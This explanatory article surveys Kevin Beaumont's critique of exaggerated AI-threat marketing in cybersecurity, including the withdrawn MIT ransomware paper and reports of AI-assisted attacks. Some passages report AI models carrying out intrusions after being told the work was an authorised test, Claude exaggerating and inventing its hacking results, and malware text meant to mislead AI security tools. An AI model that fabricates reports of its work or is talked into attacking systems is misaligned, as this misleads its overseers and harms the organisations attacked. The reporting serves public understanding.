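# Kevin Beaumont's criticism of AI marketing in the cybersecurity industry

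## Who Kevin Beaumont is and what he argues

Kevin Beaumont is a British cybersecurity researcher who investigates break-ins at companies and public bodies and writes about them for the people who defend against them. He is also a persistent critic of how the security industry talks about artificial intelligence (AI). He argues that security vendors, along with some universities and AI companies, exaggerate how much attackers rely on generative AI and then offer AI products as the remedy. In late 2025 he named this practice "cyberslop", meaning baseless claims about AI threats that security vendors, or institutions linked to them, publish for profit.

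### Career and platforms

Much of Beaumont's early reputation rests on BlueKeep, his name for a flaw in the Windows feature for controlling a computer remotely. The flaw worried defenders because a worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next, could have used it to spread. It is listed as CVE-2019-0708 in a public catalogue where anyone can check that a software flaw exists and whether a fix is available. Beaumont ran a honeypot, a decoy computer left exposed to reveal attackers, and on November 2, 2019 he reported that it was crashing and that someone was probably exploiting BlueKeep. Microsoft's researchers then worked with him to investigate the attacks, as *The new CVE-2019-0708 RDP exploit attacks, explained* (2019) recounts.

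Microsoft hired Beaumont a few months later. He had run large security operations centres, which watch an organisation's network for signs of intrusion, and in March 2020 he was about to join the group behind the Defender antivirus product, according to *Guy who named 'BlueKeep' Windows flaw joins Microsoft Threat Protection* (l33tdawg, 2020). The appointment made news partly because he had been "largely suspect" of security vendors. His title was Senior Threat Intelligence Analyst, according to HITB's *Ex-Microsoft security expert torches Windows' new 'Recall' feature*. He worked there "briefly" in 2020 (The Verge Today, *Microsoft windows recall ai screenshots security privacy issues*).

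WinBuzzer reported that when Beaumont took the post, he compared the security industry to television in its black-and-white days and pointed out that attackers could bring down major organisations with fairly simple tools. This was more than two years before ChatGPT, so the core of his present argument is older than the products he now complains about.

Many readers outside the trade know Beaumont from his 2024 post *Stealing everything you’ve ever typed or viewed on your own Windows PC*. It showed that Recall, a Windows feature that takes screenshots every few seconds and makes their text searchable, kept its records where common password-stealing programs could reach them. In the post, he denied being a former employee who hated Microsoft and pointed to another post from the same month in which he had praised the company.

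Beaumont publishes his longer pieces on his blog, DoublePulsar, and his shorter, ruder ones on the social networks Mastodon, as GossiTheDog, and Bluesky, where he describes himself as a "cybersecurity weather person". The blog consists largely of case histories. In 2023 he traced a run of break-ins by the LockBit gang to a flaw in Citrix remote-access equipment, and showed that Britain's Electoral Commission had been running a mail server with an unpatched flaw. In 2025 he wrote up the attacks on large British retailers, including the theft of customer data from the Co-op. This work is close to incident response, the job of investigating, containing and repairing breaches, which he also does for a living. He appeals to this experience when he argues about AI.

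### Threat reports as sales material

A large vendor's software runs on many customers' machines and sends back records of what happens there. The vendor uses these records, and the breaches it helps to clean up, to compile threat reports on how attackers got in, what they did next and how long it took. Other defenders depend on these reports because few organisations outside the vendors hold comparable data.

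The reports also reach the chief information security officer (CISO), the executive who usually decides which security products an organisation buys. A description of a new danger gives the CISO a reason to buy a new product, and the company that wrote the description often sells one. The choice of what to put on the first page is enough to create this effect, even if everything in the report is true.

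The vendor CrowdStrike's publicity about AI-enabled attacks is one example. It cites "breakout time", the average time an attacker needs to get from a first foothold to a second machine or to higher privileges. The average had fallen to 29 minutes by 2025, and the fastest case took 27 seconds. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, examines these figures in *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), an essay published under his professional alias, MalwareTech. The decline in CrowdStrike's own graph starts in 2021, before ChatGPT was on the market, and Hutchins finds little evidence that AI caused the later part of it. Breakout time is a useful measurement for any defender, but the suggestion that AI shortened it helps sell AI.

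Vendors conclude from such numbers that defenders must now move "at machine speed". They usually mean buying an AI agent, a system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, to do the work of human analysts. Vendors call these products "agentic AI". In late February 2026, Beaumont, posting as gossithedog, advised executives in *Tip to CISOs* to take a drink whenever they heard "at machine speed", which he translated as "buy our magic box".

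Hutchins explains the joke by pointing out that raising the alarm is only the first part of a defence. Someone then has to confirm the incident, decide what to shut down, and lock the stolen accounts, which takes days in many organisations. If the clean-up takes 30 minutes and the attacker needs 29, the attacker still succeeds even when a product raises the alarm within milliseconds. Beaumont saw something similar in his 2024 test. Microsoft's security software detected the password-stealing program he was using, but its automatic clean-up took more than ten minutes to start, and by then the data had gone. A vendor could fairly reply that the answer is better automation, but faster detection alone would not be enough.

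### The argument from incentives

Beaumont made his argument most fully in a late 2025 post, where he introduced the word "cyberslop". In it he criticised *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), a working paper by MIT researchers and staff of the vendor Safe Security. The paper tied 80% of ransomware attacks to AI, and MIT has since withdrawn it. Ransomware is malicious software that locks or steals an organisation's data so that criminals can demand payment. Beaumont's general argument does not depend on that paper.

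Beaumont argues that many CISOs are frightened because they repeatedly hear that generative AI has transformed the threat. The vendors who cause this fear profit from it, because frightened executives have budgets to spend on their products. Universities that lend their names to a vendor's research also benefit.

Beaumont's factual premise is that most breaches still begin in old ways. He wrote that if you ask any serious incident response company about initial access, meaning how an attacker first gets into a network, "they all tell you the classics", in a passage that Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* reproduces. The classics are passwords taken by infostealers (programs that copy saved logins from a victim's computer) and flaws in unpatched devices at the edge of the network, such as firewalls and remote-access gateways. He added that three years into the generative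 AI boom, "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing".

He therefore recommends what is usually called foundational security: patching, strong login checks, separating parts of the network from each other, and tested backups. These measures stop attacks that use the old ways in, and would still do so if a chatbot had written part of the code. But they earn vendors less than new products do, so they get the least promotion even though they would help most.

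A vendor's incentive to exaggerate is a reason to check its claims, but it does not make them false, since vendors can also profit from true warnings. Beaumont's argument therefore depends mainly on his premise about how breaches begin. Incident responders are well placed to judge that premise, but less well placed to judge how often attackers use AI. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) points out that AI assistance leaves no visible trace in many incidents, and that its true extent is probably greater than any vendor can prove. Sophos sells security products and has the interest Beaumont describes, but the point is hard to dispute, because a phishing email looks much the same whether a person or an AI drafted it.

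This weakens Beaumont's claim that criminals do without AI, which incident data cannot establish, more than it weakens his case for patching. The data can still show that criminals came in through an unpatched firewall, and the owner needs to patch it whether or not they used AI.

Marcus Hutchins (MalwareTech), who agrees with Beaumont about marketing, offers another explanation for why organisations neglect the basics. He notes that executives regard hardening a network as slow, expensive and disruptive to the business. Some buy monitoring services largely to satisfy an insurer. On this account, AI vendors exploit a reluctance that they did not create and that would persist without misleading reports. Hutchins's partial departure from Beaumont's argument is more telling because he is otherwise an ally. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* quotes him mocking the MIT paper too.

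### How one email can cripple a company

Beaumont's example of misplaced priorities is an organisation where a single phishing email can bring down everything. He argues that if one employee's mistake can do that, the network has a problem that no AI product will solve. MalwareTech's account of the steps from the email to the disaster helps explain why.

Suppose the email installs malicious software on one employee's computer. That machine alone is worth little to a ransomware gang, because the size of the ransom depends on how many systems and how much data the gang can lock. So the attacker looks for an account with more access. When someone logs in to a Windows machine remotely, Windows often keeps a scrambled form of the password, called a hash, in memory. If an IT technician has connected with an administrator's account to fix a problem, the attacker can copy that hash and use it in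 place of the password on many systems. With the technician's rights, the attacker moves on to other machines and eventually to the domain controller, the server that manages accounts for the whole network. From there the gang can install ransomware across the network at once.

Generative AI could plausibly have improved the first step, the email. Everything after that depended on how the company had set up its network. If the technician had used an account with limited rights, the attacker would have found nothing worth copying. Separate network zones would have confined the attacker to a few machines, and tested backups would have made the ransom easier to refuse.

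Even convincing phishing is older than chatbots. Emotet, a criminal network that had infected 1.6 million systems by its takedown in January 2021, used ordinary code to search victims' inboxes for unanswered messages and reply in their names with malicious software attached. In September 2025, Krebs on Security reported that attackers had phished one software developer and briefly planted malicious code in at least 18 JavaScript packages, which together had more than two billion downloads a week. The attack was powerful because so many people relied on the developer's account.

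Beaumont's own case histories also show the limits of foundational security. In 2022 attackers used a flaw in Fortinet firewalls before the maker knew about it, so customers had no patch to install. Someone later published the settings of more than 15,000 of the devices. He has also described two ransomware victims whose attackers apparently got in through an old version of Microsoft's mail server that had every available update. The fix was to replace the server, which costs much more than patching it.

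Patching is also limited by time, since it works if defenders finish before attackers start. Sophos gives a 2026 example in which attackers were using a flaw in Ivanti's Sentry product within 24 hours of demonstration code being published. That speed does not prove that AI was involved, but it does mean that the advice to "patch your devices" is harder for an organisation to follow than it used to be, whoever is attacking.

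Official assessments of AI have moved away from Beaumont's, but official advice remains close to his. In the summer of 2026 the security agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI models could hack into systems on their own. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) observes that the measures they recommended were mostly the standard ones, with new urgency. It also argues that AI is rapidly changing the gap between skill and ability, roughly between what people know how to do and what they can get done. This is probably the most serious difficulty for Beaumont's view, because an attack that defenders know well can still become a bigger problem if many more people can carry it out.

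### What he concedes, what he asks and whom he names

Beaumont accepts that people can misuse generative AI. In the February 2026 thread, he granted that some attackers use it to write phishing emails or scripts in PowerShell, the command language built into Windows. He argued that these repeat existing attacks, which "your existing controls should cover". This claim is narrower than his claim about AI ransomware and easier to defend, though it holds only as long as AI mostly repeats what attackers already do.

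Beaumont wants authors to speak to incident responders before publishing on AI threats, and he wants researchers and vendor staff to refuse to put their names to claims they know are untrue. He also asks for technical evidence that others can check. He is as suspicious of AI security products, including Microsoft's Security Copilot, as he is of claims about AI threats.

Beaumont jokingly named MIT and Safe Security as "threat actors", security jargon for people or groups that carry out attacks. He borrowed the format of the profiles that vendors publish about such groups under memorable names. These profiles often include indicators of compromise, which are technical traces such as file fingerprints and network addresses that other defenders can search for. The reasoning behind the joke is that a false warning that sends a hospital's security budget to the wrong place leaves the hospital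 easier to attack, so defenders ought to know where the warning came from.

Public criticism also led MIT to remove a paper that ordinary scrutiny had not. The paper, dated April 10, 2025, had been online for about half a year when Beaumont and others attacked it publicly. MIT then took it down and said a revised version was in progress, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*.

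Even so, ridicule has drawbacks. A working paper is by definition unfinished, and academics who study attacks often need a vendor's data because nobody else has it. If a bad number can put them on a list of threat actors, careful researchers may avoid the subject and leave it to marketing departments, which are less easily deterred by ridicule. The label also implies bad faith, which is much harder to show than error, and it applies to a whole institution when only a few people signed the paper. Beaumont's definition requires both a baseless claim and a profit, so it would exclude an honest mistake by a researcher with nothing to sell, but readers of a mocking post may not notice the distinction.

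He presented the post as the first of a series. It is unclear whether the series became a regular one, but he returned to the subject a few months later in the "machine speed" thread on Mastodon.

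## How many attacks involve AI

Beaumont's "cyberslop" post centres on one statistic, 80.83%. The working paper by Siegel and colleagues at MIT and Safe Security gave this as the share of ransomware events in 2024 that came from groups using AI. Its executive summary made the stronger claim that AI "drives 80% of the ransomware attacks".

The two claims are different. The authors counted the attacks of each criminal group and classed whole groups as AI users, but most readers would take the second claim to mean that someone had examined the attacks one by one and found that four out of five used AI.

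### Where 80.83% comes from

The paper names eight such groups, each with a footnote. Four footnotes cite advisories from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. The others cite pages from the security companies Darktrace, Halcyon and Check Point, and a website called AkiraDecryptor.

| Group | Events | What the footnote cites |
|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | CISA advisory |
| RansomHub | 548 | CISA advisory |
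| Akira | 314 | AkiraDecryptor article predicting AI-driven attacks in 2025 |
| ALPHV | 189 | CISA advisory |
| BlackBasta | 155 | CISA advisory |
| Cactus | 93 | Darktrace post on how it detected and stopped the ransomware |
| DragonForce | 84 | Halcyon page on an attack on one company |
| FunkSec | 74 | Check Point report on the group and its use of AI |

The eight counts add up to 2,272, which is 80.83% of the paper's total of 2,811. (Elsewhere the paper swaps the ALPHV and BlackBasta figures, which doesn't change the sum.) The percentage therefore measures the share of ransomware in the sample that came from eight busy groups. It would be the same whether they used AI in every attack or in only one.

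Hutchins made this objection in a LinkedIn post. As he read the method, all of a group's attacks counted as AI attacks if the group was "known to use AI for anything in any capacity", and the authors never explained how they knew. If a member of LockBit once asked a chatbot to tidy up a ransom note, all 815 LockBit attacks would count as AI attacks. LockBit also rents its software to other criminals, who carry out the break-ins, so that member may have had no part in most of those attacks.

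Beaumont also objected that the paper cites CISA reports as evidence of generative AI although CISA never mentioned AI in them. The four groups with CISA footnotes account for 1,707 events, three quarters of the AI total. Without them, the AI share falls from 80.83% to about 20%. Judging by its title, the source cited for Akira is a forecast for 2025, which cannot show what the group did in 2024. If Akira is also excluded, the share is about 9%. FunkSec is the only group whose footnote leads to a report directly about its use of AI, and it accounts for 2.6% of the events. These lower figures show how little of the 80.83% was supported by evidence. They are not better estimates of how common AI was, because a group can use AI without anyone publishing a report about it.

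The authors say the 2,811 events cover "the 2023-2024 period", but that is exactly the 2024 total in another of their tables, which lists attacks by year for the "top 10 AI-associated" ransomware groups. So the "total recorded ransomware events" are these ten groups' attacks in a single year. The 539 events outside the eight groups belong to Play (340) and Medusa (199), which the same table also describes as AI-associated. Counting them would make the share 100%. Even if every label were right, a sample of only these ten groups could not show what share of all ransomware attacks involved AI.

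The yearly table also lists 117 attacks by RansomHub and 34 by FunkSec in 2023. But RansomHub appeared in February 2024, and FunkSec late that year. RansomHub grew out of an older operation called Knight, so the authors may have merged the two, though the table has no note about it. No similar explanation is obvious for FunkSec. The 80.83% does not include the 2023 figures, but they are a reason to distrust the data behind it.

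### The objections and MIT's reply

In posts that TechRadar quotes, Beaumont called the findings "almost complete nonsense" and wrote that he monitored many of the groups and that the description of them as AI users was untrue. He also mocked the paper for treating the long-gone Emotet network as "AI driven". The paper's wording is slightly more careful, crediting Emotet with "AI-like features", but this appears in a list of what AI-powered ransomware can do. The wording is less careful on WannaCry and NotPetya, two worms from 2017, which the paper gives as examples of AI-powered attacks.

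Hutchins had tracked many of the same groups professionally and also said that they did not use AI. He added that several groups in the paper had stopped operating before 2023, when the study period began. This is true of Maze, REvil and Conti, which the authors used as examples of what AI ransomware can do. But none of the three is among the eight groups counted, so the objection weakens the paper's description of AI ransomware more than its percentage.

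Beaumont also complained that Safe Security, which sells an agentic AI product, pointed to the paper as evidence of the problem its product would solve. He noted that Siegel and other MIT academics sat on the company's advisory board and that the paper did not disclose this. The title page identifies two of the four authors as Safe Security staff, but it lists Siegel, the lead author, only under his MIT posts. Readers who knew of his advisory role would have had reason to weigh his judgement differently.

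Siegel responded briefly to the criticism when MIT Sloan took the paper down. He promised an updated version and repeated the paper's main points, that criminals are using AI more in ransomware attacks, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies can prepare now. This position is reasonable, and Beaumont would probably share it in part, but it is a much weaker claim than the paper's subtitle, *When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven*. If researchers still need a way to measure AI use, they did not have one when they published the 80% figure.

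By then, SecureWorld's *When Ransomware Meets AI*, a trade-press article from September 2025, had called AI "today's norm in ransomware attacks" based on the number. MIT Sloan edited its own article on the research, Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, and added a note that it had removed references to the paper. It kept the article's advice, which includes automatic patching and better reporting to executives. Most of that advice would make sense almost regardless of how many attacks involve AI.

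The promised revision does not appear in the research centre's newsletters for the end of 2025 or the second quarter of 2026, Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *Newsletter #61* (2025) and *Newsletter #63* (2026), which list many other publications. In January 2026 the centre and two European partners won a €700,000 grant for a project called CyGENT. According to Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *Newsletter #62* (2026), the researchers will use large public collections of malicious software to tell AI-driven threats from conventional ones. This approach is closer to what the critics wanted, though a program's code may not reveal whether a person or an AI wrote it.

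A year later, in October 2026, CBS News reported a similar but higher share in *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*. AI use was more plausible by then than in 2024. But "linked to" could mean that investigators found an AI agent at work in the attack, or that someone had once seen the group behind it using a chatbot. The MIT paper shows how much those two counts can differ.

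### CrowdStrike's 89% and the dispute about it

Another much-repeated figure, from CrowdStrike's 2026 threat report, is an 89% increase in attacks by AI-enabled attackers. This figure also applies the AI label to attackers, not to individual attacks. If CrowdStrike classes more groups as AI-enabled from one year to the next, the number of "AI-enabled" attacks rises even if nobody changes how they attack. The percentage also doesn't show how many attacks there were to begin with. An 89% increase could be a rise from 100 attacks to 189 or from 10,000 to 18,900.

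Hutchins discussed the figure in his September 2026 MalwareTech essay, noting that CrowdStrike's report points to a handful of attackers who use AI. He considered AI-automated attacks "still extremely rare". He thought people overestimated how common they were partly because every attack involving AI makes the news, while ordinary phishing does not.

He also gave reasons why criminals would be reluctant to use AI. A language model is slow compared with ordinary code, and WannaCry could have infected hundreds of machines in the time a chatbot takes to answer a greeting. Criminals can already rent phishing kits, malware and access to hacked networks from other criminals, usually for less than it would cost to build the same things with AI. Gangs that move through a victim's network by hand succeed often enough that they have had little reason to automate the work.

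These arguments are economic, so they depend on prices and on how well AI models work. They explain why criminals were slow to adopt AI, but adoption could speed up if either changed. Hutchins allowed for this and promised to be the first to raise the alarm if major AI attacks began.

flyingpenguin's *Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster*, a blog post written in reply, accepts Hutchins's advice on defence but attacks his reasoning. It accuses him of choosing the numbers he likes. He treats CrowdStrike's breakout times as solid and dismisses the 89% beside them, though both come from the same company's data and the same press release.

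This objection is weaker than it looks, because someone can consistently trust a company's breakout times and doubt its claims about which attackers used AI. An analyst measures breakout time by comparing two timestamps in the records of an intrusion. To call an attacker AI-enabled, the analyst has to judge what happened on a computer that the vendor usually cannot see.

The other objections are better. Hutchins bases his claim that attacks involving AI are rare largely on what he has seen inside criminal operations, and outsiders cannot check that or CrowdStrike's data. Nor can they check Beaumont's statement that he monitors ransomware groups and that they do not use AI. Both men may well be right about those groups, but neither has supplied the kind of verifiable evidence on this point that Beaumont asks vendors for.

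The post also describes a case that Hutchins left out. In June 2026 the group OALABS published the full session logs of an amateur hacker in Addis Ababa who had used two commercial AI systems, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex, to break into at least fourteen companies. His instructions were as crude as "recon this" (scout the target), and he told the systems each time that the work was an authorised security test.

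The logs are public, so anyone can see in them that AI was involved. One case doesn't show that such attacks are common, but this hacker was a beginner with an ordinary consumer subscription, and he had little need for the criminal services that Hutchins expects attackers to prefer.

### Is AI ransomware still "not a thing"?

Beaumont's late-2025 remark that AI ransomware is "not a thing" directly followed a sentence on how incidents begin, which suggests he meant that AI was not how ransomware gangs got in. If so, the remark was well founded at the time. Even people who expect AI to transform ransomware describe the preceding years as quiet. *AI Set to Revolutionize Ransomware Following “Stagnant” Few Years* (Coker, 2026) reports a forecast by Bob McArdle of the security company TrendAI that techniques will change significantly within a year, as AI makes attacks more dangerous and more profitable.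 TrendAI has products to sell, so it would have little reason to play down an AI revolution that had already happened.

Statistics on initial access cannot establish how many attacks involve AI, though, because criminals can also use AI after they are inside. *Ransomware Uses AI to Amp Up Negotiations* (Uren, 2026) describes extortion groups that use AI to gain leverage over their victims and extract more money. A leading example is FulcrumSec, a data-theft group that began operating around September 2025. If such a group gets in with a stolen password and later uses AI to work out how to press for a bigger payment, an incident responder will correctly record the stolen password as the cause, and a table of initial access will omit the use of AI.

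By November 2026, the claim that AI ransomware does not exist was no longer literally true. *3AM Hits European Schools*, an investigation by Baciu for the security company Bitdefender, describes a ransomware attack in which some of the activity pointed to a person at a keyboard and an AI agent ran other parts in a loop. Bitdefender called it the first case of this kind that it had investigated, which suggests that such attacks were still new even to a company that regularly investigates ransomware.

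The larger change came in October 2026, which people in the industry now call "Black October". On October 29, the Israeli incident response firm Sygnia was handling calls from a client in Asia, a US company hit by ransomware, a cryptocurrency company and several European businesses, according to The News International's *Cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026). Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026) reports that Guy Segal of Sygnia realised the firm could take on no more work. Other responders were also turning victims away. Some attackers were apparently overloaded too. When one US company tried to give in to the hackers' demands, it was told, "Please wait patiently. We will return when we have capacity," according to TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'*.

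These reports are awkward for Beaumont because incident responders are the people he tells everyone to ask. Responders have a commercial interest, since a shortage of them encourages companies to pay in advance for guaranteed help, but a firm that is turning customers away has less need than most to attract business by frightening people.

It is harder to say how much of the surge AI caused. Full order books show that there is more work, but only some of it consists of attacks. Sabin (2026), in *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines*, found that defenders were also struggling with newly discovered vulnerabilities and false alarms. Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, noted that not everyone in the industry agreed that firms were unable to keep up. No responder in these accounts gives a count of incidents with and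 without AI, the figure that the MIT paper claimed to have.

Government agencies have also changed their tone. At the start of November the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was still speaking mainly about the future, warning that AI-powered malware was highly likely to feature in ransomware attacks on UK critical infrastructure by 2028 (Poireault, 2026, *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*). On November 24 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones. These options remove much of the cost that Hutchins thought would deter attackers. On December 5 the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

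Both statements undercut the idea that criminals barely use AI. Beaumont made his late-2025 claim and his February 2026 remarks about phishing emails and scripts before the surge, so he was not denying it. Anyone who repeats those comments now as a description of the threat is wrong.

The NCSC's account supports Beaumont on defence. The agency found that the attacks were faster, more persistent and cheaper, but not novel, and it judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. Even if defences stop the same share of attacks, however, more attacks mean more breaches. An organisation whose basic measures stop 98% of attacks would suffer two breaches in 100 attempts, and four if AI let criminals make twice as many.

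## Reports of AI malware, AI-run attacks and AI-found flaws

A count of AI attacks is only as reliable as the individual cases it includes. Google, Anthropic and others have published such cases since late 2025. Beaumont has objected to several, usually because he thought the danger was ordinary or because outsiders could not check the claims.

### Google's five malware families

In November 2025 Google announced "a new operational phase of AI abuse", mainly citing five families of malware described in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025). Criminals had been using chatbots to help write code for some time, but Google reported that some malware now queried a language model while running on a victim's computer.

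| Family | Role of AI | Google's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| PromptSteal | An online model supplies commands for collecting documents and system details | Used in real attacks |
| QuietVault | AI tools already on the victim's machine help it look for passwords and other secrets | Used in real attacks |
| FruitShell | Contains text meant to mislead AI-based security products | Used in real attacks |
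| PromptFlux | Google's Gemini model is supposed to rewrite its code to evade antivirus products | Experimental |
| PromptLock | A model generates the scripts that steal and lock files | Experimental |

Google found that PromptFlux, which sounds the most alarming, could not yet break into a device or a network. It was designed to change its code every hour, which would make it harder to detect because antivirus products recognise many malicious programs by fixed pieces of code. In the samples Google examined, however, its author had switched off the main self-rewriting function. The program also depended on Google's model, and Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind PromptFlux.

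Researchers at New York University wrote PromptLock to show that such ransomware was possible, and the security company ESET mistook it for an active threat, as NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection* recounts. Google correctly labelled it a proof of concept but still counted it among the five.

According to Google, FruitShell contains text aimed at other people's AI but does not use a model itself. That leaves two malware families that used AI in real attacks. PromptSteal is the more important, because APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, used it against Ukraine. It was the first malware Google had seen query a language model in a live operation. But the commands it requested were for routine jobs such as copying documents, and a programmer could have written them into the program in advance.

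Beaumont remarked, fairly, that a customer who had paid for this malware would want a refund. Google also invited readers of its web page to "Get a Demo" of its threat intelligence service, which fits his account of threat reports as sales material. But Google called the technique "nascent" and showed in a table which programs were experimental. The exaggeration was mostly in the summary, and readers could correct it from the details further down.

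Six months later, Google found a case that fits the joke less well. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes the first zero-day exploit that Google believes criminals developed with AI. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't patched. This one bypassed two-factor authentication, the extra login check after a password, in an administration tool. The criminals planned to use it against many targets at once, but Google alerted the tool's maker and thinks this may have stopped them. They would still have needed a valid username and password for each target, which limits the danger but fits Beaumont's description of how break-ins start.

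Google inferred the use of AI from the exploit's code, which contained tutorial-style explanations and an invented severity score. These are good signs that a model wrote the code but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and then asked a chatbot to write the attack. Google also argued that the flaw was a mistaken assumption in the program's logic, a kind that language models are good at spotting and conventional scanners tend to miss. This argument is plausible but circumstantial. Google did not name the tool in its account of the flaw, which made the claim hard for outsiders to check.

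The same report supports Beaumont's more modest view of everyday AI use. Google found that attackers, like everyone else, mostly use language models for research and troubleshooting.

### Claude and the GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Eight days after Google's 2025 report, the AI company Anthropic made a larger claim about its own model, Claude. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes an operation against about 30 organisations to a Chinese state-sponsored group it named GTG-1002. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* overstates the number of breaches in its opening, which attributes to Anthropic a claim that the group had breached at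 least 30 organisations.

According to Anthropic, Claude did 80 to 90% of the "tactical" work. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as the move from scanning a system to attacking it. Claude scanned the targets' systems, looked for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it copied. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours while the human operator spent two to ten minutes.

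The percentage covers only the attack itself. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that people had built the software that fed tasks to Claude, and that this was the hardest part. He estimated that the campaign would otherwise have taken a team of about ten. His estimate is probably more informative than the percentage, because ordinary software already performs most of the individual operations in many attacks. For example, a conventional scanner can test thousands of addresses after a person presses one key.

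Anthropic also reported that Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes made them up. It claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to check its work, and Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Beaumont responded on LinkedIn that the report contained no indicators of compromise and that the techniques were all "off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". He concluded: "In terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report." Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements, but had not wanted to share them with the public.

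Published indicators help defenders and let outsiders check that an attack happened as described. Klein's answer covers only defenders whose organisations have an agreement with Anthropic, so it does not help a small company without one or a researcher who doubts the story.

The Stack contrasted Anthropic's report with a more detailed one that the security firm Volexity had released a month earlier about a different group with suspected links to China. Volexity believed that this group also used language models. It published indicators and admitted that no single piece of evidence could prove its conclusion. Anthropic had better evidence because it could see how the attackers had used Claude, but this also meant that everyone else had to rely on its word.

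Anthropic wrote that the attackers had relied overwhelmingly on open-source security tools, and Beaumont agreed. He concluded that existing defences would still work, while Anthropic concluded that such attacks would spread because attackers no longer needed special tools or a large team. Both could be right, because a product that detects a well-known password cracker will detect it whether a person or an AI runs it, but someone still has to deal with the alarm, and there may be many more alarms.

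Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, took a position between the two. She credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but pointed out that outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had accelerated compared with standard tools, how often people had to intervene or how reliable the results were. She asked for specifics, including examples of where the AI had failed. Her questions were more useful than Beaumont's verdict because the answers would have shown how much the 80 to 90% figure mattered.

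Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, went further than either of them and accused Anthropic of using "dubious studies" to frighten people into regulating open-source models out of existence. Like Beaumont's argument about vendors, this is a claim about motive, and it does not show that the attack was less serious than Anthropic said. Meta also had a stake in the matter because it released open models.

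Later cases have made Anthropic's general warning more credible, although they cannot confirm its account of GTG-1002. In June 2026, OALABS published session logs of a beginner breaking into companies with commercial AI. In October, International Business Times UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (2026) reported that a Chinese-speaking hacker had used AI agents to breach more than 100 company websites, and its headline put the cost at $50.

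In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. Both companies published accounts, so outsiders could compare them. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that the speed and autonomy were new but the techniques were familiar. Beaumont had said something similar about GTG-1002.

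Hugging Face drew a less comforting lesson, quoted in Willison (2026), that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders". An agent can try more routes and replace failed ones faster, and it leaves defenders with more evidence to work through. Beaumont had mocked the phrase "machine speed" as sales talk five months earlier, but Hugging Face used it to explain a break-in at its own company.

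### From 500 flaws to a public ledger

Beaumont was more specific about the evidence he wanted when Anthropic announced in February 2026 that Claude had found 500 high-severity flaws in open-source software. The journalist Dan Goodin, posting as dangoodin, asked in *I'm curious to know what people think about Anthropic's claim* whether anyone had confirmed this. Beaumont answered that it would help if Anthropic included "things like CVE numbers, Github pull requests to fix the issues". A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, so it would show what was wrong and whether the maintainers had accepted the fix. He complained that even Anthropic's specific examples lacked the information needed to find the flaws or validate the claim.

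The rest of the discussion shows why he wanted it. One participant searched the public code of Ghostscript and OpenSC for changes that looked like the fixes. Another insisted that the Ghostscript flaw already had a CVE number from 2024 and that Anthropic was taking credit for somebody else's discovery. A link to the fix could have settled the argument quickly. A third asked how many false alarms Claude had raised. Finding 500 real flaws is much less impressive if people had to pick them out of five million reports.

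Two months later Anthropic announced a far more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) called it "strikingly capable at computer security tasks" in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous to release and, through Project Glasswing, gave roughly 50 organisations access so that they could repair important software first. The security writer Bruce Schneier noted in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that the announcement mentioned thousands of flaws, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years.

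Anthropic kept most of the details secret, and this time it had a better reason. *The 'Mythos Moment'*, by profserious, reports that by Anthropic's own account, maintainers had patched fewer than 1% of the flaws. Anthropic could not link to fixes for the rest, and publishing unpatched flaws helps attackers, which is why security researchers usually tell the maintainer first and the public later. The practice is sensible, but it meant that the public had to take the most impressive number on trust.

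Beaumont was not impressed. Anthropic's leading example was a BSD flaw that had cost $20,000 to find. In a thread that spring, he passed on Hutchins's point that Anthropic had only made the system crash, and that flaws of that type almost never let an attacker take control. Beaumont added that the test would be whether any of the open-source flaws turned out to be important. He also noticed that government agencies were not issuing the urgent advisories he expected. This point is weak, because such advisories usually tell people to install a patch, and few patches existed yet.

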